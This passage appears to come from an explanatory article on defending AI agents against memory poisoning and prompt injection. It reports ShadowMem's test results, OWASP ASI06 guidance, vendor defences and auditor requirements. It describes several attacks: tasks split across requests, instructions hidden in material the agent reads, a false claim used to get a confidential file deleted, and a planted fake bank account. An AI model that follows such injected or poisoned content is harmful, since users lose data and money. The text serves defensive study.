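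ShadowMem reduced the success rate from 100 to 8.3 per cent for attacks in which a malicious user spreads a harmful task over several requests. It allowed 17 of 18 harmless tasks (94.4 per cent). Before training, the same design rejected everything, so it stopped every attack but completed no harmless tasks. In another test, attackers repeatedly hid instructions in the material the agent read. Their success rate fell from more than 90 per cent to zero with each of three agent models, and the agents completed almost as many harmless tasks as before.

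Attackers who knew the design but couldn't see the notes succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent when they could read both the notes and the judge's reasons and used a stronger model to rewrite the attack. In one successful attack, the attacker first claimed that a confidential file was an outdated copy, then asked the agent to delete it. ShadowMem accepted the claim because nothing in the session contradicted it.

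The claim that the supplier has a new bank account is also plausible, and nothing in the session contradicts it. Wang and colleagues place memory poisoning outside the scope of their method. The notes would catch the fraud only if they lasted from March to April and recorded that the account number came from an email. A provenance label does this more simply.

### What the guidance asks for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes memory and context poisoning as ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* defines it as planting false knowledge, biased reasoning or hidden triggers in an agent's memory, document stores or context window. A co-lead for ASI06 writes on OWASP's site that the central problem is an agent that carries untrusted input forward.

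*OWASP ASI06*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists five defences against bad information in memory: checking content before storage, separating memory by user and customer, scoring entries by their source, letting unverified entries fade, and having a person review high-risk uses of memory. PointGuard sells products for some of these. The evidence varies widely, both for these defences and for the other measures that act after storage.

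| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Labels that persist in memory | Small live attack tests of *MemLineage* |
| Endorsement by several parties, or approval of one action | Formal proofs about simplified systems by Louck and in *PerMIT* |
| Separate memories for each user | Leak tests with synthetic users |
| No standing instructions from outside | An inference from how procedures direct an agent |
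| Expiry or fading | Recommended, and one part of a wider defence by Sunil and colleagues |
| Restoring an earlier version | Tests of whether the restored memory behaves correctly |
| Removing an item and its derivatives | Deletion tests, mostly with ordinary information |
| Human review of high-risk uses | Recommended |

In their survey, Lin and colleagues turn several of these measures into requirements that an auditor could check. The system should authorise every write, be able to trace each entry to its origin, return entries only to people entitled to them, restore an earlier state, and show that deleted content stays deleted. They don't report a complete system that meets all five. An agent that remembers nothing would easily pass most of these checks, so they also require the agent to reach a minimum score on work that depends on memory. That minimum must be fixed before the test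 and be higher than the agent's score with its memory switched off.
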